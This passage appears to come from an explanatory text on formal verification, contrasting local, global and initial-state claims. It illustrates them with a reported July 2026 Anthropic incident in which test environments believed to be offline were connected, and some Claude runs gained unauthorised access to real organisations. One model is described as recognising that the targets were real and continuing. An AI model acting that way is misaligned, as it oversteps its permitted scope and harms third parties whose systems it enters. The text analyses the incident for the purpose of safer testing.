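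An incomplete description of the environment undermines local claims too. "AX working" at idle concerns a single state, but one undescribed transition from idle can make it false. "AG not deleted" at idle starts from that one state but covers the agent's entire future. A claim about the program's output on one input is safer, since it depends only on the program and the computer that runs it. But the proof must still be about the right program and the right computer, so the objection about the machine in the room applies to every reading.

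The difficulty of measuring initial conditions affects local claims most. A proof about the idle state is useful only if the agent is actually in that state. A global proof holds whichever of the described states the system is in. Initial-state satisfaction falls between the two, because the engineer only has to know that the real starting state belongs to the set I. A larger set makes this easier to confirm by measurement, but it also makes it harder to prove that the system satisfies the specification.

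### When the starting state was wrong

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes tests in which the starting state was not the one the testers had assumed. Claude models had to break into simulated computer systems, and Anthropic told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. The machines were in fact connected, because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that provided the test environments. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had reported just days earlier that its own models had hacked another company.

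The testers described only states without an internet connection, so "the model never reaches a real organisation" was true at all of them. Checking the claim only at the starting state would not have helped, because their description of that state was wrong. Including states with an internet connection would have exposed the danger.

The error also affected the models' choices. A policy acts on what the AI observes, so it can't treat a simulated target and a real one differently if both look the same. But in some runs, there were signs that the targets were real. One model recognised this and continued, another convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the newest one stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. However, Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and the wrong description doesn't explain why the first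 model continued.

Anthropic had made the assumption of no internet access explicit by writing it into the prompt, but neither company had checked that it was true. Anthropic says testing every possible route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.
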